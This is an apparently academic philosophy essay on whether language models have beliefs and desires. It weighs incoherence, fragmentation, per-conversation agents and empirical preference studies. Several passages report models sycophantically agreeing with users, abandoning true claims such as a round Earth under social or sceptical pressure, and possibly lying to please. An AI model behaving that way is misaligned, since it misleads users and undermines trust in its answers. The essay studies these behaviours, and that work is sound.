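Perfect rationality is too much to ask because checking whether beliefs are consistent can take too long. Suppose someone's beliefs concern 100 simple claims, each of which could be true or false. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that checked a trillion every second for one that made all the beliefs true could take 40 billion years, about three times the age of the universe. Cleverer methods are often far quicker, but nobody has found one that is quick in every case. The same limit applies to language models and anything else that computes its answers.

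However, "sometimes" and "some" don't set a usable threshold. A program that removed one inconsistency in every thousand would meet the condition as stated. Replacing "some" with "most" would be stricter, but it is hard to see why a system that resolved 51 per cent of its contradictions should have beliefs when one that resolved 49 per cent had none. The percentage would also depend on which questions the researchers happened to ask.

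A more useful question is which contradictions a system avoids. A minimally rational believer should avoid blatant contradictions and draw obvious conclusions, even if it misses subtle ones. By this standard, Gemini's answers about the Ajay River are worse than a mistake about a double negation, because few inferences are more obvious than the one from "the river is north of the salt flat" to "the salt flat is south of the river".

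What is obvious to a person may not be obvious to a model. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss the well-known difficulty models have had counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", and so have no direct access to the letters. The failure is then more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. But any failure could be excused by saying that the question must have been hard for the model, so the excuse is legitimate only if there is independent evidence for it. If tokens explain the strawberry failure, for instance, the model should do better when there are spaces between the letters.

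*Criteria of Rationality and the Problem of Logical Sloth* (1991) gives a different minimal standard for rationality, which requires people to remove incoherence from their beliefs once they know about it, but not to go looking for it. Researchers could apply this standard to a model by showing it two of its own conflicting answers and asking what it now thinks.

A model may withdraw an answer merely because someone has challenged it. Suppose a model revises one of its answers in 90 per cent of cases when a user correctly tells it that two of them conflict, and in 85 per cent of cases when the user says this falsely. It is then mostly deferring to the user rather than correcting inconsistencies. The difference between the two rates is better evidence of minimal rationality than either rate alone.

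Cherniak's account is therefore a good reply to anyone who thinks that beliefs require perfect coherence. But Cherniak doesn't say exactly how much coherence they do require, so his account doesn't settle whether a particular model has enough.

### Several bodies of belief in one mind

Cherniak allows believers to be inconsistent but doesn't say how to describe what an inconsistent person believes. Such a person's beliefs can't all be true, and in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction. But a woman with contradictory beliefs about her street doesn't therefore believe that the moon is made of cheese.

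Lewis proposed a solution in "Logic for Equivocators" (1982) and illustrated it with a mistake of his own. He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explained that his beliefs were divided into fragments, which guided him in different situations. According to one fragment, the street ran east to west and was parallel to the railway. According to another, the railway ran north to south and was parallel to the street. Each fragment was consistent, and he never used both at once. When he put them together, he concluded that both the street and the railway ran roughly from north-east to south-west.

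The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo develop this idea in two papers. In *Fragmentation and information access* (2019), they argue that to explain what someone does, we have to say both what information she has and under what conditions she can access it. One of their examples is a bank manager who always dials the combination of a safe correctly but might be unable to write it down.

In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) develop this idea into a version of decision theory. Their theory gives a person several sets of credences, rather than the usual one, and each set governs the choices she makes under a particular condition. She makes each choice by maximising expected utility using the credences for its condition. The theory also requires local coherence, so that obvious logical facts become available to her as her attention shifts.

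The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz uses a chess example to show why access matters. A player makes a move without realising that it allows an easy checkmate. He knows the rules and can see the board, so in a sense he already has all the information he needs, but he doesn't access it in time. Schwarz finds fragmentation a more promising explanation of this mistake than the idea that the player gave some credence to an impossible situation in which the move was safe.

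The theory that minds are fragmented still requires beliefs to be coherent within each fragment, but not between fragments. If it is right, contradictory answers from different situations aren't enough to support the argument from incoherence. A defender of the argument also has to show that a model's answers are incoherent within a single situation, or that they don't divide into situations in any useful way.

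#### Fragments and wording

Suppose that a model answers differently when someone rewords a question. One explanation is that the wordings activate different fragments. In the river example, Gemini's two lines of written reasoning conflict, but each is fairly coherent by itself. Perhaps one fragment contains the belief that the river is further north, and another contains the belief that such comparisons between continents are meaningless. (This assumes that the written reasoning reflects what produced the answers, which Arcuschin and colleagues give reason to doubt.)

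If this explanation is right, then when the second fragment is active, the model should also deny that the salt flat is *north* of the river, but it should have no trouble with questions about two cities in India. If it also said No to simple questions about Indian cities, whatever the right answer was, a habit of saying No would be the better explanation. The model also didn't always give the same answer to the salt flat question when the wording stayed the same, so if the explanation is right, something besides the wording must help determine which fragment is active.

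In the parliament of rankings that Chawla and colleagues fitted to models' choices, the weights represent how often a model uses each ranking. A theory of fragments should also specify *when* a model uses each fragment, which is what makes the theory useful for prediction.

#### When there are too many fragments

An unlimited number of fragments can fit any set of answers. If a model gives 1,000 answers, we can attribute 1,000 fragments to it, each containing one belief and active for one question. No set of answers would then count as incoherent, but the theory would just be a list of the answers.

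Dennett's test for real patterns helps decide when to add another fragment. Suppose a single set of beliefs correctly predicts 70 per cent of 1,000 yes-or-no answers. Recording the exceptions takes about 880 bits. If two fragments, each active for one style of question, predict 95 per cent, the exceptions take only about 290 bits. The second fragment is worth adding if it and the rule for when it is active take fewer than 590 bits to describe. If ten fragments predict 97 per cent, the exceptions take about 190 bits, and the further saving of about 100 bits is unlikely to be enough to describe eight more sets of beliefs.

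The test also favours large fragments. Lewis's beliefs about the street would have affected which way he walked, how he drew a map and what directions he gave. A fragment that affected only his answer to one question, worded one way, would hardly be a body of belief.

Fragmentation is least convincing as an explanation when a contradiction occurs within a single short answer. In March 2025, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model answered iron and gave its atomic number as 27. It then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. We could attribute the opening of the reply to one fragment and the end to another, but the question and the circumstances were the same throughout. A simpler explanation is that the model began with a wrong answer and found the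 right one as it wrote out the sequence.

### When the answer is "partly"

The argument that incoherence rules out beliefs and desires in language models seems to depend on the assumption that a system must either have a given belief or lack it. Schwitzgebel has long denied this assumption. In a 2001 article, he discussed cases such as a man who is gradually forgetting an old roommate's surname. The man might recognise the name in a list but fail to recall it when asked. There is no precise moment at which he stops believing that this was the roommate's name. For a while, the best description is that he partly believes it.

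This follows naturally from dispositionalism, the view that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as a believer of it typically would. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* (2026), Schwitzgebel gives the example of someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. She will tend to say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted when she sees them, and think less of a friend's taste if he buys a pair. On Schwitzgebel's view, having these dispositions robustly, across many situations, is all there is to having the belief. He compares beliefs to personality traits. A person who is talkative at parties but quiet at work may be extraverted in some ways and not in others.

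He calls the view superficialism because, on this view, a person's behaviour, conscious experiences and inferences settle what she believes, whatever the deeper facts about her brain. One of his arguments for it is practical and involves two friends. Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan has all the same dispositions but a completely different internal structure. If we decided that Jordan didn't strictly believe it, but "schmelieved" it, we would soon want a word for what the two friends have in common. That word would be more useful than "believe" or "schmelieve", because we care about beliefs mainly because they help us predict how people will act, feel and reason.

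Some representationalists object that superficialism is unscientific because it ignores the structures that cause behaviour. Schwitzgebel replies that those structures belong to the science of humans or mammals, and that a general theory of belief shouldn't depend on details that intelligent aliens might lack.

Language models raise a further difficulty for him, because he thinks conscious experience is part of belief. A system with the right behaviour but no experiences would be an in-between believer at best. He therefore introduces a second notion, belief*, which requires only the right behaviour and inferences. Roughly, a model believes* a claim if it consistently affirms the claim when asked, relies on it when relevant to something else, rarely denies it or what obviously follows from it, and keeps doing this unless it gets evidence against the claim.

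Incoherence and instability count directly against belief*, and Schwitzgebel concluded that models were generally too incoherent and unstable to have it. When he asked ChatGPT 4.5 whether waffles are better than eggs, it sometimes chose waffles, sometimes chose eggs, and sometimes wouldn't choose. But he thought that models did very well on common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France. He also warned against demanding too much consistency, because people are far from consistent, and noted that the technology was changing fast.

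On this approach, whether a model has a belief* depends on the topic. It may believe* that Paris is the capital of France, have no belief* about waffles, and be somewhere in between on the order of the elements. If it contradicts itself about waffles, we can still attribute the belief* about Paris to it. Schwitzgebel doesn't expect anyone to find a sharp boundary between a model's beliefs* and what he calls its "wobbly responding". He recommends attributing a belief* when doing so is good enough for the purpose at hand.

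However, saying that a model "partly" believes something can be a way to avoid the question. If all we know is that a model partly believes that the river is north of the salt flat, we can't predict its next answer. A useful description has to specify the model's dispositions. In this case, the model denies that the river is further south but often fails to infer that the salt flat is further south. The word "partly" adds very little to that description.

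The word "belief" is useful when the pattern of dispositions is nearly complete, because it lets us predict dispositions we haven't observed. Anyone who knows that Trina finds plaid dungarees hideous can guess how she will react if her sister wears them to a wedding. If we have to list every disposition separately, we are no longer explaining what the system does by its beliefs. In-between cases are a reason to reject a strict boundary, but they don't show that every incoherent system is in between, since a system whose dispositions were scattered enough would lack the belief.

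### Do human lapses depend on a rational core?

A sceptic can accept all this about people and still reject the comparison with models. When people are incoherent, she may say, they depart from a rational core, and we explain the departure by what they believe and want. Tversky's students wanted to win money, and some apparently thought the differences between neighbouring discs were too small to worry about. Their circular choices make sense given that desire and belief. A model's contradictions may have no such explanation. If it outputs No because similar questions in its training text usually came before a No, this explains its mistakes and many of its correct answers too, and there would be nothing left for beliefs to explain.

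Some evidence suggests that people have a rational core. Tversky thought that his students used a shortcut that approximates what he called their "true preference". Such a shortcut is usually reliable because the world isn't designed to exploit it, but he had designed his gambles to do so. Nearly all the cycles appeared where he predicted, and all of them ran in the predicted direction. If the students had been choosing at random, about as many should have run in the opposite direction. He also cites Kenneth MacCrimmon's study of business executives, which suggests that people who discover that their choices are intransitive tend to change them.

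Faced with this reply, the sceptic allows that people have beliefs and desires despite being incoherent, so she no longer claims that incoherence rules them out. Instead, she claims that models lack whatever makes human incoherence compatible with having them. A perfectly coherent system could lack it too, such as a program that always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet. So besides showing that a model contradicts itself, she needs to know why it does.

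Human lapses may not all be departures from a rational core. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic began in 1971, people often choose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over a bet with a low chance of a large one, but then put a higher price on the bet they turned down. It is hard to say which bet they prefer. It is also hard to say what someone prefers if they would choose to save 200 people for certain but would gamble when the same options are described differently. Such people may have no settled preference about the options until someone asks. They still want money and want fewer people to die, so the core may consist of broad desires rather than a complete ranking of options.

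It is even less clear that models lack such a core. Grzankowski and colleagues compare a mistake that models make with a human one. In a well-known riddle, a car crash kills a boy's father, and the surgeon at the hospital says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given this answer even to a version in which the mother is the one who died. People make a similar mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. They readily answer "two", although Noah built the ark. In both cases, a familiar question seems to prompt a familiar answer too quickly. We still attribute beliefs about Noah to people who answer "two".

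A sceptic could say that people have other ways of thinking and models have only the habit. To defend this, she would have to meet two conditions that Grzankowski and colleagues set for any argument that beliefs are superfluous. Her explanation must be incompatible with the explanation in terms of beliefs, and it must be the better of the two.

The explanation that a model "only predicts the next token" doesn't clearly compete with the claim that it has beliefs. Treating the two as rivals commits the redescription fallacy, since a system might learn to predict text partly by forming beliefs. The explanation also fits every possible answer equally well, so it can't be used to predict which mistakes a model will make. A more specific explanation is that the model gives the usual answer to any riddle that resembles one it has often seen. This does compete with the claim that the model understood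 the altered riddle, and it predicts further mistakes, but it covers only familiar riddles. To reach a conclusion about everything a model does, the sceptic would also need explanations like this for its successes on unfamiliar questions.

Some of the evidence for a rational core in people would be weaker if it came from a model. Tversky's students said that preferences should be transitive, and most language models would probably say so too. But the models' training text contains many statements of this principle, so a model could repeat it without being guided by it. Grzankowski and colleagues accept a similar argument about consciousness, that training on human descriptions of experience plausibly explains why a model can produce them.

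So human lapses may differ from a model's contradictions, but the sceptic hasn't shown that they do. Contradictory answers can't show it by themselves, because both sides expect them. A more informative test would be how a model's mistakes change when they matter more. Tversky tried something like this with another 36 students. With the original gambles, 13 of them showed the pattern of choices that leads to a cycle. When he doubled the differences in the chance of winning, so that ignoring them would lower the students' expected winnings more, only 6 did. We would expect this of people who take shortcuts but want to win. If a model's cycles became rarer in the same way, on gambles unlike any in its training text, it would be harder to argue that habit alone explained its choices.

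## Replies that explain the variation: one believer per conversation, or one steady goal

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways of explaining the instability of language models. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Conflicting answers from different conversations would then be disagreements between agents, just as two people can disagree about which of two places is further north without either being inconsistent. Or perhaps a model has one steady goal, such as pleasing the user, and its answers vary because different answers serve that goal. Similarly, a salesman who recommends different cars to different customers may not be inconsistent, because he wants to make a sale each time. Goldstein and Levinstein think both replies are worth developing, but they don't commit to either.

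### A separate agent in each conversation

Suppose someone asks a model for a poem one day and starts a new conversation the next day to play chess. On the first reply, the chess-playing agent has no interest in poetry, but it does want to win. Beliefs and desires could then explain what happens in each conversation, even though no single set of them explains both. (The theory that minds are fragmented divides up the beliefs of one believer, whereas this reply counts several believers.)

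If each conversation has its own believer, researchers have to look for incoherence within a single conversation. Gemini's conflicting answers about the Ajay River came from separate conversations, so they wouldn't count as evidence of incoherence.

The reply fits well with a popular account of what chatbots do. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a character. Developers begin the context with a description of, for example, a helpful and knowledgeable assistant. A model trained to continue text then produces what such an assistant would plausibly say. The conversation adds to this description and can override it, so users can draw the model into playing a very different character. In February 2023, for instance, Microsoft's Bing chatbot claimed to be in love with a user.

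Shanahan and colleagues think that a model is more like an improviser than an actor who knows the part in advance, because many different characters fit the text so far. They call this a superposition of characters, meaning a probability distribution over characters that narrows as the conversation continues.

They illustrate the idea with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object at the start and sticks to it, but a model can just keep each answer consistent with its earlier ones and choose an object that fits them at the end.

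Suppose that a model is equally likely to name any of eight objects: a dog, a cat, a trout, an oak, a rose, a car, a kettle or a spoon. When the user asks whether the object is alive, the model has a 5/8 chance of answering Yes. If it does, that answer stays in its context and rules out the car, the kettle and the spoon. The model then has a 3/5 chance of answering that the object is an animal, which would leave the dog, the cat and the trout. If it gives that answer, it has a 2/3 chance of answering that the object has fur. If the user gives up after that answer, the model is equally likely to name the dog or the cat.

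The chance that the game goes this way and ends with the dog is 5/8 × 3/5 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/8. It would be the same if the model had picked one of the eight objects at the start, so one game can't show whether it did. But the user can make the software generate the last reply again. Shanahan and colleagues say that the model will then sometimes name a different object, which shows that it had never settled on the first. (A model could avoid this by recording its choice in private notes.)

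Now suppose someone asks the three questions in three separate conversations. The probabilities of a Yes are 5/8, 3/8 and 2/8, and the answers are independent. About 30 per cent of the time, the three answers can't all be true of the same object, because they imply, for example, an animal that isn't alive. Each conversation is a separate game, so this isn't a contradiction.

### What makes it the same agent?

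The philosopher David Chalmers has asked what we are talking to when we talk to a language model. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) lists the options he considers: the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a "virtual instance" of the model that may be spread across several machines, and a thread, which follows one conversation from machine to machine. According to the abstract of his talk for Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture*, Chalmers prefers virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. He compares them with the characters in the television series *Severance*, whose office workers can't remember their home lives while at work. He calls them "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs", terms that leave open whether the beliefs are real.

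The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that nothing of the right kind lasts for a whole conversation. One reply might come from a data centre in Vancouver, the next from Virginia and the next from Texas. He argues that only a written record continues. But the use of several machines doesn't by itself show that nothing else lasts. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* describes Chalmers's comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which also runs on several machines around the world.

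In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) give a fuller answer to Birch. They argue that a character exists in the exchange between the model and the user, not inside any one copy of the model. Following the philosopher Derek Parfit, they think a mind continues over time if its earlier states affect its later ones in the right way. For example, a chatbot that a user has told off for being condescending may apologise more readily later in the conversation. If two copies of a model would respond identically to the same text, it makes no difference which one produces the next reply.

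Keeling and Street think a conversation can contain more than one character. A character can change gradually and remain the same character, as a child remains the same person when she grows up. But if a user enters a prompt designed to defeat the model's training, and its behaviour changes suddenly and radically, a new character may have replaced the old one. A contradiction alone isn't enough to show this, because then no character could ever be incoherent. There must also be some independent sign of a new character, such as a change in aims and manner.

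The reply also explains some kinds of variation better than others. The poetry and chess conversations differ because the user asked for different things, but Gemini gave different answers to the same question about the salt flat. Nothing distinguished those conversations before the model produced its first word, so if each had its own agent, the agents started with the same beliefs and came to differ only through the random choice of words. Perhaps a few words early in the written reasoning led the model to one answer. That would be a strange way to form a belief about geography, and nobody could predict which belief a new agent would form.

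Agents that run on the same model also share a great deal of knowledge. Nearly all of them will say that Paris is the capital of France, for example. Describing this shared knowledge once, then adding what is special to each conversation, is far shorter than describing a thousand believers separately. On Dennett's test for real patterns, that is a reason to attribute the shared knowledge to something that lasts longer than a conversation. The reply is therefore most convincing for goals and information that a particular conversation supplies, and much less so for contradictions about general knowledge.

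### Belief or imitation?

Shanahan and colleagues think a model that stays consistent with its earlier answers might only be imitating someone who has beliefs. They imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup and that says France are the champions. On their view, the model is playing a character who believes this, rather than believing it itself. However, their account is mainly about base models, and they say it is unclear how well it fits models with further training.

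Keeling and Street test the idea with a game of Dungeons and Dragons. Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict what the queen will do from her desire to keep order at court. He can predict it just as well from Roberta's desire to keep the game going and her beliefs about the queen. Roberta's mind also explains what happens when she stops the game to argue about the rules. The players' two minds therefore explain everything that four would, so there is no need to suppose that the queen and the bard have minds too.

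Keeling and Street argue that there is no player behind a chatbot's character. Several copies of a model, or different models, may produce a single conversation. And when a trained model receives something other than a dialogue, it behaves much like a base model and shows no unified psychology. They conclude that if attributing beliefs to the character is the best way to predict the conversation, and no other mind explains it, then the character plausibly has those beliefs.

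The point about several copies is weak, because Keeling and Street say that a character can survive a change from one copy to another. If so, it isn't clear why a player couldn't. The point about other kinds of text is stronger. But even if there is no player, the character may not have a mind. Keeling and Street accept this for a model told "You are a pirate." The instruction and the model's ability to continue text are enough to explain its pirate talk. Attributing beliefs to a character explains something only if the character does more than follow its instructions.

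A researcher could test for this by inserting into a transcript an answer the model never gave, such as that the Ajay River is south of the salt flat, and then continuing the conversation. If the model is imitating the transcript, it may repeat the false answer when asked the same question but still place the river in the northern hemisphere. If the model has beliefs that the transcript helps to shape, it should either change its related answers to match or retract the inserted one.

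Beliefs should also respond to evidence. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that nobody has a belief unless they can change it in response to strong evidence against it. A model's internal settings don't change during a conversation, but Goldstein and Levinstein argue that it can still meet this condition by learning from its context. If a user gives it the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi, for example, it often does better when asked about Marie Curie's. That example isn't very persuasive, because the model may just have picked up what sort of answer the user wants. A more persuasive example would be a model that changed its answers when a user gave it good evidence but not when the user merely insisted.

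### Whether views survive pressure

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested the second half of this. A core belief, in their sense, is one that so many other beliefs depend on that giving it up would force wide changes. They tried to talk models out of five claims:

- the Earth isn't flat
- the Apollo landings were real
- evolution is true
- 2 + 2 = 4
- Madrid, rather than Barcelona, is the capital of Spain.

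They regard the last of the five as the least central. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026.

The researchers appealed to friendship, argued that a model only repeats its training data, exploited the model's earlier concessions and criticised its way of arguing, but gave no evidence against any of the claims. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement.

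Every model gave way in at least some of these conversations. The eight older models usually did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship or partnership were enough to move all of them. Some of the newer ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted these appeals but eventually yielded to philosophical scepticism. They first conceded that their confidence only reflected their training data, then accepted that they couldn't justify rejecting any particular claim, and finally gave up the claim in question. Sokol and colleagues say that no model took the obvious option of admitting that it couldn't answer the argument but keeping the belief anyway.

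In these conversations, staying consistent with their earlier concessions helped move the models further from what they would say in a new conversation. If each conversation has its own believer, that believer can lose even its most basic beliefs before the conversation ends.

It is hard to know how often this would happen, because Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and recorded a failure if the model gave way in any of them. A model that gave way one time in ten would still have a 41 per cent chance of failing at least once in five independent runs. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether a dialogue stopped once the model gave way or continued for all 20 turns. This matters because a model that soon returned to the truth would be more stable than one that didn't.

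Counting suspended judgement as a failure also makes the test stricter. A philosophy student may say in a seminar that she can't be certain that 2 + 2 = 4 and then count her change correctly in the café. Sokol and colleagues didn't test people with the same conversations, so the results can't show that models are less stable than people.

Some of the models may also have been pretending. After a user asked DeepSeek Reasoner to be vulnerable and take a risk, it replied that the Earth is flat. GPT-4o described a sun that circles overhead like a lamp. The researchers told the models not to pretend and excluded openly hypothetical answers, but they acknowledge that a model could pretend without saying so. They suggest checking whether a model's internal representation of the claim changes when it changes its answer. A simpler check would be to ask the model, later in the same conversation, to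 plan a flight from Chile to Australia. If it still chose a route that makes sense only on a globe, its flat-Earth answer would look much more like pretending than a change of belief.

### One steady goal

The second reply attributes the pretence to a single agent with the same goal in every conversation. If a model wants to please its users, it may tell them things it doesn't believe. Goldstein and Levinstein say that contradictory answers would then be evidence of lying and wouldn't show that the model has no beliefs.

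Some evidence supports such a tendency. Sokol and colleagues cite a study by Mrinank Sharma and others, who found that models trained on human ratings tend to agree with what a user says, whether or not it is true. The raters probably preferred agreeable answers. The older models that accepted a flat Earth for the sake of a friendship fit this pattern.

But a model can tend to agree with people without having the goal of pleasing them. On Stalnaker's definition, someone who has a desire acts differently when her beliefs about how to satisfy it change. Suppose a model learns that one user enjoys being corrected and another hates it. If it wants to please them both, it should correct the first and agree with the second. If it agrees with both, it probably just has a habit of agreeing.

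A goal of pleasing the user also can't explain variation unrelated to what users want. If a model's choice depends on which of two equally welcome options comes first, something else is influencing the choice. Nothing in the question about the Ajay River suggests that a user would be happier with a wrong answer, so this goal doesn't explain why Gemini contradicted itself.

Shanahan and colleagues propose a way to distinguish three kinds of false answer. If a model is making things up, its answers will vary widely when they are regenerated from the same context. If it is playing someone who is honestly mistaken, its answers will stay much the same. If it is playing a deceiver, its answers may also stay the same, but they will change with the listener. For example, a model might play a dishonest car dealer with two buyers, one who knows the car's mileage but not its age and one who knows its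 age but not its mileage. The dealer should lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage, so a researcher who played both buyers could expose the deception.

By this test, Gemini more likely had no settled answer to the salt flat question than lied about it. A liar with a steady aim should have told the same lie to anyone who asked the same question, but two of Gemini's answers to the salt flat question, picked at random, would differ about 47 per cent of the time. For the river question, the figure is only about 2 per cent.

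The steady-goal hypothesis is easy to protect from evidence like this. If a model agrees with the user, it wanted to please him. If it disagrees, it thought he would value honesty, and if it refuses to answer, it was trying to please its developer. Some of these explanations could be true. Sokol and colleagues note that OpenAI has reported training GPT-5 to be less agreeable, and some newer models in their experiments stuck to the facts even when the user threatened to end the conversation. But ten yes-or-no answers can form 1,024 patterns, and if we decide what the model was trying to do only after seeing its answers, the hypothesis fits all of them. We can test it only if we specify beforehand whom the model wants to please, what it thinks will please them and when it will lie.

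Even if the hypothesis is true, it justifies attributing fewer desires to a model than it first seems to. Suppose a model gives the diner's circular answers about soup, salad and pasta because it thinks each one is what the user wants to hear. Its preferences aren't circular, but it has no preferences about food. The model would have beliefs about its users and one desire, and it would only be pretending to have most of the other desires people attribute to it.

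The two replies also differ on where the mind is. The steady-goal reply requires a player behind the characters, and Keeling and Street argue that there isn't one. Shanahan and colleagues also deny that a base model has goals of its own which its characters serve, and say that it has no "true authentic voice". The replies could be combined only in a weaker form, in which each conversation has its own agent and training gives all the agents a similar wish to please.

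### Doubts about agents built on models

A coding agent may plan a program, write it and fix its own mistakes, and Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to describe such an agent as having beliefs and desires. But they have three doubts about agents built on language models.

Their first doubt is that an agent gets its goals from a user, so the desire we attribute to it may add nothing to the user's instruction. People often get their goals from others too. An employee may want to sell cars because her manager told her to, but she usually also has a reason of her own, such as her wages. On the steady-goal reply, the agent's own reason could be that it wants to please the user. On the one-believer-per-conversation reply, the desire has to explain something that the instruction doesn't. For example, an agent told to win at chess might recover from a lost piece by finding a new plan that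 nobody suggested.

They also point out that agents have no lasting memory, so they don't build up beliefs over time as people do. But a desire doesn't have to last long to be real. A person with severe amnesia can want to finish a crossword. A short-lived agent could even want something in the distant future, such as for a student to pass her exam next month. The desire only has to last long enough to guide several actions, since a single action could serve many different desires. A steady goal would have to last much longer, but training could have stored it in the model's fixed settings rather than as a memory. Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish representations stored in those settings from those that arise in response to a particular text.

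Their remaining doubt is more serious for both replies. They cite the philosopher Raphaël Millière's argument that current training gives models shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt and doesn't teach them to weigh one norm against another. For example, if training makes a model both helpful and cautious, the wording of a dangerous request may determine which tendency it follows. Such a model could change what it seems to want mid-conversation, and no single goal would explain the change.

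Goldstein and Levinstein recommend testing how models' strategies in games change when researchers vary the prompts. They cite experiments by Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues with a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. An early version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers if it had previously been the player receiving them.

A researcher could repeat this game many times with different instructions. If a model's offers differed between conversations but followed a consistent strategy within each one, that would support the idea of a separate agent in each conversation. If the offers changed with what the user wanted, in ways the researcher had predicted, that would support the idea of a steady goal. But if a trivial change of wording mid-game changed the model's strategy, neither reply would explain why.

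## How coherent current models' answers are

Several studies have measured how coherent language models' answers are, and their results seem to conflict. In one set of experiments, the most capable models almost never had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In another, even good models often failed a simple test with improved options. The results are easier to reconcile if we know how similar the options were, what the researchers averaged over and how small an inconsistency they counted.

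In nearly all these experiments, the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation. If each conversation has its own believer, the results measure how much different believers agree, not whether any one of them is coherent.

### Utility functions fitted to forced choices

The best-known evidence of coherent preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as getting a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders and counted how often the model chose each outcome.

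They then fitted a utility function to the choices. A model doesn't always give the same answer, so they assumed that an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x 76 per cent of the time. If both variances are 0.1, it should choose x almost 99 per cent of the time.

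The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately for models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam used to measure capability. Cycles also became rarer, and in the largest models three outcomes picked at random formed a cycle less than 1 per cent of the time. Random answers would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers to three comparisons are cycles.

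How often cycles appear depends partly on how similar the options are. Suppose a model chooses A over B 95 per cent of the time, B over C 95 per cent of the time, and A over C 99 per cent of the time. If its answers are independent, they will form a cycle about 1 per cent of the time. With more similar options, the three figures might be 55, 55 and 60 per cent, and the answers would form a cycle 24 per cent of the time. Three options drawn at random from 500 very different outcomes will seldom be that similar, so a low rate of cycles shows that a model has a rough ranking but is little evidence of how coherently it ranks similar options.

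Averaging over the two orders also hides some instability. A model that always picked the first option would choose each outcome half the time, and the method would treat it as indifferent between all 500, although none of its answers expressed indifference. The results also depend on forcing the model to choose. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Graham and colleagues reported that it chose a neutral option on such questions whenever one was available.

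Mazeika and colleagues also tested gambles, which involve something like belief. If a model's preferences fit expected utility, the utility of a 50 per cent chance of $100 should be halfway between the utilities of $100 and nothing. The gap between the gamble's utility and that midpoint shrank as models became more capable. It also shrank when the model had to supply its own probabilities, for example when the researchers compared the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election with the utilities of particular candidates winning. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

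An interpretationist should count these results in favour of attributing desires, because the same ranking predicts many of a model's answers across separate conversations, and the model can't see its earlier answers in the later ones. But models could also give these answers because they have learned which outcomes people generally write about as better, whether or not they want anything. That would also explain why models from different developers had increasingly similar utilities as they became more capable, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlap in the models' training text.

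Evidence relevant to representationalists comes from probes that the researchers trained to predict the fitted utilities from a model's activations. In larger models, the probes' predictions explained the choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. This shows that the activations contain information about the utilities, but not that the model uses it when it chooses.

### Improving an option one step at a time

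Ajayi and colleagues tested whether a model's preferences survive small improvements to the options. They turned outcomes from the earlier experiment into seven-step ladders, each with the original outcome in the middle and one property improving at each step. For example, a generator might go from poor to excellent. They compared every step of 100 ladders with the same 30 unrelated statements, running 20 separate trials for each pair, ten in each order, at temperature 0.

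For each pairing of a ladder with a comparison statement, this gives a curve of seven win rates. A win rate is the share of trials in which the model chose the ladder's statement. Suppose the win rates, from the worst step to the best, are 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90. The curve never falls, so it passes the test of strict monotonicity. If the fifth win rate were 0.45, the curve would fail the test, because the model would choose the fifth step less often than the worse fourth step. A model's score is the percentage of its 3,000 curves that pass.

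| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Mistral Small | – | 59.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | – |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | – |
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1% | – |

These scores don't rise steadily with model size. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 Standard both with and without reasoning, and the tiny Ministral 3B scored about as well as Standard did with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models on the outputs of larger ones may make them more coherent, but they didn't test this.

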